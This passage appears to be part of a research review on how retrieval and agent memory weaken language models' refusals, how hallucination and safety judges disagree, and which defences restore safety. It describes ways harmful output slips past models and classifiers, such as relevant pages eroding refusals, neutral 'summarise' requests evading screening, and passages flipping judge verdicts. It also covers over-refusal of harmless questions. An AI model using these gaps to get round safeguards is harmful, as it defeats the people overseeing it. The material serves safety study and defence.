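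These results overstate the effect on ordinary RAG. The texts in the benchmark average 5,424 words, and people wrote the instructions to provoke unsafe responses to those texts, some of which may have contained harmful material. The headline safety rate also counts a case as safe only if the model responds safely both with the instruction before the text and with it after, while the comparison without text requires only one safe response.

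Llama 3.1 8B does badly here but was hardly affected by unrelated text in the other two studies, perhaps because irrelevant text weakens its refusals only when there is a lot of it. The random articles in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's printed example total well under 2,000 words. But the studies also used different tasks, and no one has tested the same requests across the whole range of lengths.

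Shortening relevant text helps a little. When Nawal and colleagues replaced each page with a 400-word summary, the average rise in harm across six models fell from 0.92 to 0.58 points. Some of that improvement may be due to details the summaries left out rather than the shorter length.

### Agents that retrieve their own past work

Some agents store notes on finished tasks and retrieve the relevant ones for new tasks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether these notes affect safety when every stored task was harmless. The models' weights did not change, so any change in safety had to come from the retrieved notes.

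The agents carried out more harmful tasks with the notes than without them. To check whether length was responsible, Zhao and colleagues removed the notes and lengthened the general instructions by the same amount. The table gives the share of harmful tasks that succeeded in BrowserART, a test of agents that use a web browser.

| Model | No notes | Retrieved notes | Longer instructions, no notes |
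|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3 8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

On average, the notes added 12.2 percentage points and the longer instructions added 1.4. A test with simulated household robots showed the same pattern, averaging 23.3% without notes, 29.9% with notes and 22.7% with longer instructions. This is strong evidence that length is not the main cause, at least for inputs of this size.

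Zhao and colleagues attribute the damage to the content of the notes, which mostly explain how to complete tasks and never when to stop. They read the cases that had turned from safe to unsafe and put most of them down to such instructions. Some of the instructions were routine ("open" and then "place"), and others were harmless only in their original setting. But in the household test, they put 39% of Claude's cases down to notes that had helped it format its output correctly. In those cases, the agent had been safe only because it was failing at the task, much as An and colleagues suspected of Gemma.

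When the agents also stored notes on harmful tasks they had refused, their unsafe behaviour rose much less, but they began to decline harmless tasks. Retrieved text can therefore make a model refuse too little or too much. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that harmful passages in the input can also lead a model to decline a harmless question in ordinary RAG. The agents' notes on their own refusals seem to have done more for safety than a web page's warnings did in Nawal and colleagues' test, perhaps because the notes gave the agents examples to copy.

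### Whether more documents make it worse

Studies disagree on whether retrieving more text weakens refusals further. In An and colleagues' test, refusals kept weakening as paragraphs were added, but in Yu and colleagues' test they changed little after the first document. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o became less safe as it retrieved more notes. In *LongSafety*, the decline in GPT-4o's safety levelled off, while the Llama models' safety kept falling.

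The type of model doesn't explain the difference, because Yu and colleagues used a small Llama model, whose decline levelled off. Ranking may be a better explanation, since a retriever puts the most relevant text first and the tenth document adds length but little relevance. If relevance matters most, the effect should level off once the model has one good document, unless the later ones are also on the subject. None of these studies measured the relevance of each extra document, so they can't test this.

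### Instructions and tool formats

Yu and colleagues suspected that instructions to search and summarise steer a model towards finishing the task instead of judging it. The evidence is mixed. Nawal and colleagues gave their agents the same tool and instructions whether the page was relevant or not, yet only relevant pages raised the average harm score. The two-step version, which included the agent instructions, was no more harmful than pasting the page in without them. The instructions therefore don't appear to do much harm without relevant text, though they may add to the harm when the text is relevant.

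The technical description of a tool may matter more than the instructions. An agent's input usually includes a list of its tools in a structured format, with fields for each tool's name and settings. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined how these descriptions affect a model's internal activity. They used the "refusal direction", a pattern in that activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, which they found by subtracting the average activity for one kind of request from the average for the other. They then scored new requests by how strongly each matched the pattern, and calculated how often a harmful request scored higher than a harmless one, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance.

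For Llama 3.1 8B, this measure was 0.927 in an ordinary chat and 0.740 with the full agent input. Adding harmless text of about the same length to the chat lowered it only to 0.916. When Pan and colleagues rewrote the tool descriptions as plain text with the same meaning, it rose to 0.885. When they kept the format but replaced the meaningful words with made-up ones, it was 0.776. Two other small models showed the same pattern. The format of the descriptions therefore lowered the measure more than their length or meaning did.

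The model's behaviour changed as well. Llama refused 58% of the harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% as an agent. If every response that wasn't a refusal complied, that is a shift of about 3.8 in log-odds. This figure reflects the full agent input, not the format alone. That input included a list of tools, and the requests asked the model to act, whereas RAG users mostly ask for information. A fixed pipeline that pastes passages into a prompt has no such list, but a search agent does, so the tool description could cause some of its lost refusals before it retrieves anything. This may partly explain the large drop Yu and colleagues saw with their simplest agent, which introduced a tool and a document together.

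### Mismatch with safety training

An and colleagues suggested that models refuse less with documents because the input no longer resembles the requests in their safety training. Taken broadly, this means any unfamiliar input should weaken refusals. The results for tool formats are consistent with this, as is the effect of random words on the smaller Llama in *LongSafety*. But the bicycle article and the longer instructions in Zhao and colleagues' test also made the input less like a short chat request, and neither made the models much more harmful.

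A narrower version fits more of the evidence. Developers train models to answer questions from documents, and most of those questions are harmless. When a harmful request arrives with text on the same subject, the model may treat it as another reading task. An unrelated page would not have this effect because the model could not find an answer in it. Relevance and mismatch would then be parts of one explanation, and the effect should vary with how each developer mixed safety examples and document tasks in training. That would explain why refusals fall so much more in Qwen 2.5 7B than in Gemma 3 12B, but nobody outside the companies knows enough about the training data to check.

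Researchers could test the narrower version by having a model open a relevant page and then making the harmful request without mentioning the page. If harm rose, the page's subject alone would be enough to cause the increase. If harm stayed at the level Nawal and colleagues found with the bicycle article, the cause would be the combination of a relevant text and an instruction to use it. A developer could then keep the retriever unchanged and concentrate on teaching the model to refuse harmful requests that tell it to use a retrieved text.

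## How the two effects are measured

An and colleagues labelled each answer safe or unsafe, Yu and colleagues counted refusals and also scored safety out of five, and Nawal and colleagues scored harm from 1 to 5. Some of the disagreement about retrieval and safety may come from these different measures rather than from the models. Studies of hallucination vary just as much in what they check answers against, how heavily they weight errors, and who does the checking.

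### Checking an answer claim by claim

A judge model or a person can score a long answer by splitting it into claims and marking each as supported or unsupported, as SourceCheckup does. One way to combine the marks is to report the share of claims that are supported. A stricter way is to fail any answer that contains an unsupported claim. An answer with nine supported claims and one unsupported claim scores 90% by the first method and zero by the second.

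Evaluators measure faithfulness by checking a model's claims against the retrieved documents, and factuality by checking them against reliable outside sources. Suppose the page that misprints the date of the moon landing as July 1968 also names Armstrong as the first man on the moon. The model answers that Armstrong was the first man on the moon, landed in July 1968, and was 38 at the time.

| Claim | Retrieved page | Outside sources |
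|---|---|---|
| Armstrong was the first man on the moon | Supported | True |
| He landed in July 1968 | Supported | False |
| He was 38 when he landed | Not mentioned | True |

The answer scores two out of three on both checks, but each check rejects a different claim. A filter that removed unfaithful claims would delete Armstrong's correct age and keep the wrong date.

Checking a model's claims against the world is harder than checking them against the retrieved documents, because no source covers everything. When a judge finds nothing about a claim, the researcher has to decide whether to count it as an error, leave it out or keep searching. This problem doesn't arise with the documents, because the judge has all the evidence.

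### What a wrong answer costs

Suppose two systems are each asked 100 questions. System A gets 80 right and 20 wrong. System B gets 70 right and 5 wrong, and declines the other 25. A is more accurate, at 80% to B's 70%. But if each right answer adds a point and each wrong answer subtracts one, B scores higher, with 65 to A's 60.

With C for the share of correct answers, W for the share of wrong ones and k for the cost of an error, the score is

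Q = C − k·W

B scores higher than A once k, the penalty for a wrong answer, is greater than two-thirds. The penalty also determines when a system should answer. If the system has a probability p of being right, answering scores p − k(1 − p) on average and declining scores zero, so answering raises the expected score only when p is above k / (k + 1). That threshold is 50% when k is 1 and 80% when k is 4. Under plain accuracy, k is zero, so a guess can never lower the score.

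Whether a score penalizes wrong answers can reverse a finding about retrieval. In Joren and colleagues' test, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 9.6% of questions correctly and 40.4% wrongly when its documents were insufficient. Compared with declining every question, the model scores 9.6 points higher if only correct answers count, but 30.8 points lower if each wrong answer subtracts as much as a correct one adds.

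The scoring rule also affects comparisons between search agents. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of Google benchmarks, one of which gives every model the same web search tool. On that benchmark, OpenAI's o3 answered 74.8% of the questions correctly and declined 7.3%, leaving about 17.9% wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 73.2% correctly and declined 16.9%, leaving about 9.9% wrong. The leaderboard ranks by plain accuracy, which puts o3 ahead. With a penalty of one point per error, Claude would lead by 63.3 to 56.9.

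Do Rosario and colleagues compared three commercial RAG products with k set at 4, but gave the products no information about the penalty. Google's product had the highest accuracy, but OpenAI's led on the penalised score, by 0.862 to 0.793.

Most of that gap arises because the researchers also applied the penalty to correct answers to the 18 questions that the corpus did not cover, on the grounds that those answers had no support. Without this rule, the scores would have been about 0.872 and 0.848. When k is 1, OpenAI's product leads by about 0.925 to 0.916 with the rule, but Google's leads by about 0.938 to 0.929 without it. The rule suits a law firm that wants every answer to come from its files, but not someone who wants true answers from any source.

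### The same answers under different judges

Judges can disagree even after the researcher has settled these questions. In *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2025) built RAGLens, a detector that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether an answer departs from its documents. They applied it to 450 answers by Llama 2 7B, then had the model revise each answer using either a general warning or a warning that also marked the suspicious words. Three judge models estimated the hallucination rate before and after revision, and two people assessed 45 of the answers.

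| Version of the answers | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | o3 | People (45 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.8% | 37.8% | 64.4% | 71.1% |
| Revised after a warning | 42.2% | 36.4% | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| Revised with suspicious words marked | 39.1% | 34.2% | 58.9% | 55.6% |

On the original answers, o3 found hallucinations 27 percentage points more often than GPT-4o did. The best form of feedback reduced the rate by only four to six points, as measured by the judge models. Judging the original answers with o3 and the revised ones with GPT-4o would have made the rate appear to fall from 64% to 34%, nearly all of it because the judge changed.

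The human figure does not show exactly how far off each model was, because it comes from only 45 answers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 82%, and the two people agreed with each other 78.3% of the time. Still, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B probably missed many hallucinations. Every judge's results showed that the feedback helped and that marking the words helped more.

Automatic claim checkers can be unreliable too. Xiong and colleagues compared several with human labels on answers by Llama 2 7B. They used balanced accuracy, which averages a checker's accuracy on faithful and unfaithful answers, so guessing scores 50%. FActScore, which splits answers into small factual claims, scored 53%, RefCheck 65%, RAGAS 68% and RAGLens 76%. The same methods would probably work better with a stronger model than the Llama 2 models used in these tests.

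Judges agree much more often when they only have to compare a short answer with a reference. Do Rosario and colleagues used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as judges, and all three gave the same verdict 98.9% of the time. Deciding whether a date matches the reference date is easier than deciding whether every detail of a long summary follows from its source.

### What a grounding benchmark measures

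Benchmark designers often call an answer "grounded" when the supplied documents support it. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used test of grounding, and Cheng and colleagues later updated its judges. Each request comes with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to use only that document. The tasks include answering questions, summarising and rewriting, in fields such as medicine, law and finance.

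The judges fail an answer if it contains even one ungrounded claim. That rule alone would reward a model for saying very little, so they also fail evasive answers. For example, if a user asks why a company's revenue fell, an answer that says only that the company faced challenges fails even if it is grounded.

In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at keeping to a document, with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 69.9%, GPT-5 at 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro at 69.0%. The margin of error was about two points for each, so only Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly different from the others. Gemini 3 Pro did much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at answering factual questions from memory (76.4% against 63.2%) but worse at keeping to a document, so a model can gain knowledge without becoming more faithful to the text it is given.

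The first version of the benchmark produced higher scores. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents*, a 2025 review, reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash led the original leaderboard with 83.6%. Google kept the same questions for the later version but replaced the three original judges with two new ones and revised their instructions, so the lower scores do not necessarily mean that newer models are less faithful.

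Cheng and colleagues compared possible judges with human ratings of 320 answers. Their published precision and recall figures imply that people rated 252 of these answers as grounded and 68 as ungrounded, and that the judges performed as follows:

| Judge | Version | Answers passed | Ungrounded answers caught (of 68) | Grounded answers wrongly failed (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | First | 96% | 10 | 3 |
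| GPT-4o | First | 85% | 20 | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | First | 77% | 19 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Second | 77% | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | Second | 64% | 46 | 69 |

People passed 79% of these answers. The original judges would have passed 86% on average and the new ones 70%. Changing the judges alone would therefore lower the score by 16 points, which is more than enough to explain the lower scores on the new leaderboard.

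A judge's overall accuracy can mislead when most answers are grounded. Gemini 1.5 Pro's verdicts matched people's on 81% of the answers, more than either new judge's, because it passed almost everything. But it missed 58 of the 68 ungrounded answers. Cheng and colleagues chose the new judges using a measure that weights accuracy on grounded and ungrounded answers equally.

The new judges are stricter, but they also fail many good answers. At the rates in the table, a model that never made an ungrounded claim would score only about 78%. This is a rough estimate, because judges probably make different mistakes with different models' answers. Still, the leader's score of 74% does not mean that about a quarter of its answers contain an ungrounded claim.

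### Refusals, labels and scores

Researchers usually measure safety in RAG systems by counting refusals, labelling answers as unsafe or scoring their harm. The refusal rate is the easiest to understand, but it doesn't measure how harmful the other responses are. When a user asked Phi-4 about intercepting network traffic, it replied that doing so without permission was illegal and explained how to guard against it. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found many responses like this, which were neither refusals nor harmful.

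A refusal rate also counts refusals from unwillingness together with refusals from a lack of information. Sorting refusals by reason does not fully solve this. One Gemma response gave both reasons: the documents did not cover the request, and discussing it would be unethical. The judge could choose only one reason and put the response under "other".

A binary unsafe label is based on the answer's content, but it is the same for a minor policy breach as for detailed instructions for a weapon. It also depends on what the judge considers unsafe. Indira Saravanan and Fraser point out that information suitable for a trained intelligence officer may not be suitable for a schoolchild.

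Scoring harm from 1 to 5 shows how harmful each response is, but an average can hide how the responses vary. For example, two models would both average 1.4 over 100 harmful requests if Model C refused 90 (scoring 1 each) and complied fully with 10 (scoring 5 each), while Model D refused 60 and gave slightly inappropriate responses to the other 40 (scoring 2 each).

| Measure | Model C | Model D |
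|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 90% | 60% |
| Share scoring 3 or more | 10% | 0% |
| Average harm score | 1.4 | 1.4 |

C is safer by refusal rate and D by unsafe-response rate, but their average scores are the same. Most people would prefer D, since it never gives a seriously harmful answer. If a study published the full distribution of scores, readers could calculate all three measures.

### How far safety judges disagree

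Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured agreement between their three safety judges using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.66 for LlamaGuard and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the two pairs that included ShieldGemma.

Kappa matters here because most responses were safe, which inflates the raw agreement rate. LlamaGuard flagged 14.1% of all responses and WildGuard 19.6%. At those rates, a kappa of 0.66 means they gave the same label to about 90% of responses. But they both flagged only a little over half of the responses that at least one of them flagged.

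The differences were greater on some subjects:

| Subject | LlamaGuard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard | At least two judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% | 13.0% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% | 15.8% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% | 19.8% |
| Assault | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% | 21.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% | 21.5% |
| All subjects | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% | 17.4% |

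In the benchmark, five models each answered 20 questions on fraud under four conditions, giving 400 responses. WildGuard flagged about 65 of them, LlamaGuard 59 and ShieldGemma one. ShieldGemma has no policy specifically on fraud. Its four policies cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. On chemical weapons, it flagged more responses than either WildGuard or LlamaGuard.

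No judge is therefore the strictest on every subject. A researcher who used only ShieldGemma would find almost no harm on a benchmark about scams and a lot on one about weapons. This difference doesn't show in the overall rates because ShieldGemma's low and high figures largely cancel out. A majority vote helps, but when one judge almost never flags a subject, the result depends on whether the other two agree.

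The three judges still showed similar trends, so the finding that models gave the most unsafe responses when they had the harmful answer is more reliable than any particular rate. An and colleagues judged responses only with Llama Guard 2, so the size of the increase they found is less certain than its direction.

### When the judge also reads the documents

Retrieval can change a judge's verdict as well as the model's answer. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five safety classifiers. Products use such classifiers to screen requests and answers, and researchers use them as judges. Three of the five were versions of Llama Guard, and the other two were open OpenAI models instructed to act as classifiers.

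One study retrieved five Wikipedia passages for each of 6,795 harmful requests. Five classifiers then judged whether each request was safe, with and without the passages. The verdict should have stayed the same because the request did, but on average it changed for 10.9% of requests, ranging from 3% to 24% across classifiers. About 72% of these changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. The share of harmful requests labelled safe rose by 7.3 percentage points when the passages were included.

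She and her colleagues then tested the classifiers on 54,179 answers by eight models. Each classifier judged every answer twice, once with only the user's question and once with the passages as well. The verdict changed for 8.4% of answers on average. They read 150 of those answers and found that adding the passages had made the verdict wrong in 64% of them.

One passage caused most of the changes, and adding up to ten made only a small difference. Random passages also caused changes, though slightly fewer than relevant ones as measured by most of the classifiers used to judge answers. A dense retriever gave similar results to BM25, with somewhat fewer changes.

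The passages mostly shifted verdicts on requests towards "safe". When She and colleagues repeated the test with 1,569 harmless requests, about two-thirds of the changes corrected a mistake, because the classifiers had wrongly flagged many of these requests without the passages. Verdicts on answers shifted less consistently. In a hand-checked sample of 200 changed verdicts on answers, including 50 on answers to harmless requests, 46.5% went from safe to unsafe and the rest from unsafe to safe.

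This could bias a study of RAG. If a researcher gives the judge each model's full input along with its answer, the judge will see passages only for the answers produced with retrieval, so some of the difference in the unsafe-response rate could come from the judge. Changes in opposite directions would partly cancel out in the overall rate, but a researcher couldn't assume this for every judge.

The obvious solution is to show the safety judge only the question and the answer. This could make some answers harder to judge, such as one that refers the user to "the second method" in a document. A judge of faithfulness still has to see the documents.

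Telling the classifiers to ignore the passages reduced the number of changed judgments for all five on answers and for three on requests. But for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes on requests were mistakes. Giving the larger OpenAI model more time to reason reduced its rate of changes by only 0.5 percentage points on requests and 1.5 on answers.

### Controls for a sound comparison

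To find out what retrieval does to a model, a researcher needs to keep everything else the same and check that the judges are measuring the right thing.

| Control | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The same instruction in every condition | An order to use only the documents could cause the change |
| The same documents for every model | A poor retriever could make one model look safer or less accurate |
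| A baseline without retrieval | The model's existing errors could look like effects of retrieval |
| Several judges | One judge's blind spot could decide the result |
| Human checks | The judges could all make the same mistake |
| Repeated runs | A chance difference could look like an effect |

Neither An and colleagues nor Indira Saravanan and Fraser used the same instruction with and without documents. A neutral instruction, such as "Answer the question, using any documents supplied", would work in both cases. Researchers could then add the stricter instruction as a separate condition to measure its effect.

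The baseline should use the same model and settings, which outside researchers often can't arrange with a commercial product. Saving the retrieved documents and giving each model the same ones solves the second problem in the table, but leaves out the effect of the retriever. A company that wants to know how safe its whole product is should also test it with the real retriever.

Human checks need a carefully chosen sample. If only 0.3% of a model's answers are unsafe, a random sample of 100 would contain none about three-quarters of the time, and people reading it would learn almost nothing about whether the judges recognise unsafe answers. People should therefore read a random sample plus extra answers that the judges flagged or disagreed about. The researcher should then adjust the results because those extra answers are overrepresented.

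Repeating a test may not be enough. Indira Saravanan and Fraser set their models to choose the most likely next word instead of picking at random, so a second run would probably produce nearly the same responses. A better test would also vary the wording of the questions and instructions, since Ganesh and colleagues found that paraphrasing a question can change both the documents retrieved and the answer. With 346 questions, a difference of one percentage point is only three or four answers, so a few changes in wording could easily reverse it.

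## Whether training and system design can keep the gains and restore refusals

If retrieval unavoidably weakens refusals, any system that uses documents well will also give more unsafe answers. If the weaker refusals come from a gap in current training and design, a developer should be able to build a system that keeps the extra accuracy and is at least as safe as the model without documents. One such system would be enough to show that retrieval doesn't have to weaken refusals, at least for the requests tested.

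### Telling the agent to check itself

The easiest remedy is a more careful prompt. Yu and colleagues added two instructions to their agents. Before searching, the agent had to consider ethical, legal and safety concerns, then reword its query or explain why it couldn't proceed. After writing an answer, it had to check the answer for accuracy, relevance and ethical problems and revise it if necessary.

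They write in their summary of contributions that such prompts "fail to prevent" the decline in safety, but in their results section they call the prompts a partial remedy. The figures support the milder description. The table shows refusal rates averaged across five models, each run as three different agents.

| Test | No retrieval | Agents | Agents with safety prompts | Share of lost refusals restored |
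|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (bias) | 90% | 66% | 80% | 58% |
| AIR-Bench (bias) | 75% | 52% | 60% | 36% |
| XSTest (harmful requests) | 97% | 80% | 86% | 36% |
| SafeArena (harmful requests) | 84% | 61% | 73% | 50% |

Across the four tests, the prompts restored about 46% of the lost refusals. They raised the refusal rate in 50 of the 60 combinations of model, agent and test, but fully restored it in only two. One was Llama's AutoGen agent on SafeArena, where the rate rose from 61% to 82%, the same as Llama without retrieval. On BBQ, the same agent's rate rose from 45% to 77%, compared with 80% without retrieval.

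The prompts restored about 60% of the lost refusals for Llama and 58% for Gemma, but only 39% for Mistral, 29% for Qwen and 27% for GPT-4o-mini.

For GPT-4o-mini, refusal rates probably understate the benefit of the prompts. Its Wikipedia agent refused 68% of the SafeArena tasks without the prompts and 70% with them, but its average safety score rose from 4.10 to 4.46 out of 5. On XSTest, it refused less often with the prompts (76% instead of 85%), yet its safety score was slightly higher. The prompts included instructions to revise answers as well as to consider refusing, so the agent may have written safer answers instead of declining.

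Yu and colleagues compared accuracy on ordinary questions only for agents without the safety prompts, so we can't tell whether the prompts made the agents less useful. They also compared the prompted agents with a model that had neither retrieval nor a safety prompt. That model might also refuse more often if given similar instructions, in which case the prompts closed less of the gap than the table suggests.

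### Filtering pages, requests and answers

An operator can also use a classifier to screen web pages before the model reads them. Nawal and colleagues tested this with Llama Guard 3 on 1,498 pages. It flagged 39.4% of the pages that supplied the harmful content and 18.8% of those that opposed the harmful act. It let about three-quarters of all the pages through.

*SafeSearch* reports similarly weak results from filtering a search agent built on Qwen 2.5 7B. The agent gave harmful answers to 36.3% of the requests in StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful instructions. Removing unsafe documents lowered this to 35.2%, and blocking unsafe search queries lowered it to 31.1%. Both results fit An and colleagues' finding that most unsafe answers occurred when the retrieved paragraphs were harmless, since a document filter is not meant to remove harmless paragraphs.

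Shortening the pages didn't solve the problem either. Across six models, Nawal and colleagues found that 22.2% of responses were harmful (scoring 3 or more out of 5) without a page and 46.9% when an agent read the full page. The rate was 38.9% with a short summary and about 45% with only the five chunks that best matched the request. A retriever that selects chunks by relevance to a harmful request will tend to keep the text that weakens refusals. Summaries brought Llama 3.1 8B's rate slightly below its level without a page but had no effect on Phi-4-mini's.

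Screening the finished response worked much better. Llama Guard 3 checked each request together with the model's response, and the researchers counted every flagged response as a refusal. The table gives averages for eight models.

| How the model received the page | Harmful responses before filtering | Harmful responses after filtering | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No page | 24.6% | 3.6% | 7–9% |
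| Pasted into the prompt | 37.9% | 5.0% | 14–18% |
| Opened before the request (two-step) | 38.1% | 4.3% | 15–19% |
| Opened by an agent after the request | 46.4% | 5.1% | 21–25% |

Filtering shrank the difference between the agent's rate and the rate without a page from 21.8 percentage points to 1.5. Nawal and colleagues emphasise that the agent's rate was still 42% higher in relative terms, but an operator deciding whether to switch retrieval on would probably care more about the absolute difference.

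The filter's downside is harder to judge. Its false-positive rate was much higher with the agent than without a page, so it would block more acceptable responses. But all the requests in this test were harmful, so the test doesn't measure how often the filter would block answers to legitimate requests, such as a doctor's question about overdoses. Those mistakes matter more than blocking a mild response to a harmful request. The filter did avoid one known weakness of safety classifiers, which is that their verdicts can change when their input includes the retrieved text. It was given only the request and the response.

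A system can also check the request before the model answers. Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.1% of 577 harmful cases when it saw only the request, but only 86.1% when it also saw the retrieved page. It flagged none of 488 harmless trivia questions in either setup.

The figure for requests alone is probably high because most requests in the test set state their purpose openly. When Nawal and colleagues replaced each one with a neutral instruction to summarise the page, the combined check flagged only 35.0% of cases. They treat this as a gap in the defence, because a harmless-looking request could still draw harmful material from the page. But some of those cases should have passed, since summarising a page that warns against a crime is legitimate. The 42.2% figure for pages that supplied the harmful content is more worrying, because the check missed most of them.

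Some design changes may reduce harm without making the model less useful. Having the model open the page before it sees the request modestly reduced harm and also raised average accuracy on a small trivia test from 68.5% to 85.0%.

### Training an agent to search safely

*SafeSearch* describes a training method that, unlike these filters, changes what the model has learned. The method rewards a search agent for accurate answers to ordinary questions and for safe behaviour on harmful requests. Its training data mixed 79,168 question-answer pairs with 12,204 harmful instructions.

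The method uses reinforcement learning. For an ordinary question, the agent earned a point if its answer matched the reference. For a harmful request, leaving out a small penalty for bad formatting and an overall scaling factor, its score was

F + 0.01 · Σ 0.9^(t − 1) · v(q_t)

F is −1.5 if a judge model labels the final answer unsafe, and between 1 and 4 if the answer is safe, with higher scores for more helpful answers, as in OpenAI's safe-completion training. The second term scores the agent's search queries, where q_t is the query at step t. The value v is +1 for a safe query and −3.5 for an unsafe one, and later queries count for less. Without this term, the agent would learn only from the final answer, with no signal about which search led to an unsafe one.

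The next table gives results for Qwen 2.5 7B. The first three number columns give the share of harmful answers to harmful requests from the Redteaming Resistance Benchmark (RRB), StrongREJECT, and WildTeaming, which disguises the purpose of its requests. The last two give the share of correct answers on question-answering tests.

| System | RRB, harmful | StrongREJECT, harmful | WildTeaming, harmful | TriviaQA, correct | HotpotQA, correct |
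|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without search | 16.2% | 14.3% | 81.7% | 39.2% | 19.7% |
| Fixed pipeline | 44.3% | 51.0% | 87.3% | 48.8% | 30.9% |
| Search agent, no extra training | 29.1% | 27.3% | 83.9% | 45.5% | 28.1% |
| Agent trained for accuracy only | 32.4% | 36.3% | 87.3% | 54.9% | 38.3% |
| Agent trained for accuracy and safety | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 54.9% | 39.8% |

The agent trained for both accuracy and safety was safer and much more accurate than the original model without search, and it was as accurate as the agent trained for accuracy alone. This is strong evidence that retrieval can make a system more accurate without making it less safe than the model it started from.

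This comparison doesn't rule out that search makes a model less safe. The model without search received none of the extra safety training, and it might have become even safer if it had. Measuring any remaining harm to safety would require giving both systems the same safety training and comparing them.

Much of the improvement came from searching less. The agent trained only for accuracy searched on 63% to 73% of the harmful requests, depending on the test, while the agent also trained for safety searched on 5% to 22%. The second agent had mostly learned to decide before it read anything, so its low harm rates are weaker evidence that a model can read relevant text and still refuse. The improvement may not carry over to a fixed pipeline, which retrieves documents for every request. The untrained Qwen agents were already safer than fixed pipelines built on the same models, perhaps because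 they could choose not to search.

A simpler reward, without the query term or the helpfulness bonus, made the agent about as safe as the full method did. Harmful answers fell to 3.0% or less on all three tests. But the safe answers on StrongREJECT were less helpful, averaging 1.61 out of 4 compared with 2.65 for the full method. The query term and helpfulness bonus therefore seem to matter most for keeping safe answers useful.

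The smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, did less well. Training it for safety as well as accuracy lowered its harmful rate from 63.5% to 15.0% on StrongREJECT, but only from 88.6% to 48.9% on WildTeaming. The largest model the researchers trained had 7B parameters, so they couldn't test whether the method keeps improving with size.

There are two reasons to expect weaker results in practice. The safety training used instructions from WildTeaming's training set, which makes the WildTeaming test easier than a test with unfamiliar disguises. The judge model that scored the final answers also appears to have supplied the training reward, so the agent could have learned to score well with that judge in particular. Human ratings or a different judge would be a better check.

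*SafeSearch* also claims that training agents only for accuracy makes them less safe. The table supports this, but with a second training algorithm, GRPO, accuracy training instead lowered the harmful rate on StrongREJECT, from 27.3% for the untrained agent to 20.0%. Adding the safety rewards lowered it further, to 0.5%, so the main result held under both algorithms.

### Teaching models when to trust a document

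A reliable model needs a similar balance between resisting false documents and using correct ones. Sun and colleagues developed a training method, selective context preference optimisation (SCOPE), that aims for both.

The training used questions that a model answered correctly by itself but wrongly after reading a misleading hint. For each question, the model was trained to prefer a correct response over its own misled one. The same pair of responses was used in four settings, in equal shares: with the misleading hint, with no added text, with a correct hint, and with irrelevant text. This mix kept the model from succeeding simply by learning to reject all added text.

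With the method, misleading hints turned 16.3% of Qwen3 4B's correct answers wrong, down from 35.0%, and 20.6% of Llama 3.2 3B's, down from 31.5%. Accuracy with correct hints stayed at 98.1% for Qwen and rose from 78.5% to 80.0% for Llama.

Training only on the misleading hints made Llama more resistant to them but lowered its accuracy with correct hints from 78.5% to 56.4%. A developer who tested only misleading hints would have seen the improvement and missed the drop.

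A plain warning in the prompt provided much of the same resistance without training. It lowered the share of answers that turned wrong to 18.3% for Qwen and 21.6% for Llama, while accuracy with correct hints fell by less than two points for both. Training was still better overall, but an operator who can't retrain a commercial model could reasonably start with the warning.

Sun and colleagues aimed for correct answers, not refusals, and didn't test harmful requests, but their design could still be useful for safety. A developer could train a model on harmful and harmless requests, each with and without relevant documents, so that it learns to judge the request regardless of the accompanying text. This would test whether refusals weaken because safety training includes too few examples with documents.

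### Teaching models to decline without losing answers

A model also has to recognise when its documents don't contain the answer. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach this. In half of the training examples, the retrieved passages include the evidence needed to answer the question. In the other half, distracting passages replace that evidence. The passages come from several retrievers, because a model given obviously irrelevant text could learn to spot irrelevance without learning to judge whether evidence is sufficient.

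The model gets 0.5 points for following the required format and another point for correctly judging whether the evidence is sufficient. If the evidence is sufficient, the model can get more points for quoting the right evidence and giving the right answer. If the evidence is insufficient, the model must say so, but it may still offer a best guess from memory with a warning. The guess gets no points, so training doesn't reward lucky guesses.

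The researchers report that a four-billion-parameter model trained on 2,000 annotated examples beat earlier methods on overall accuracy and balanced answering and declining well. Adding a warning to a guess wouldn't by itself protect against harmful requests, because some of the harmful details in An and colleagues' tests came from the model's memory.

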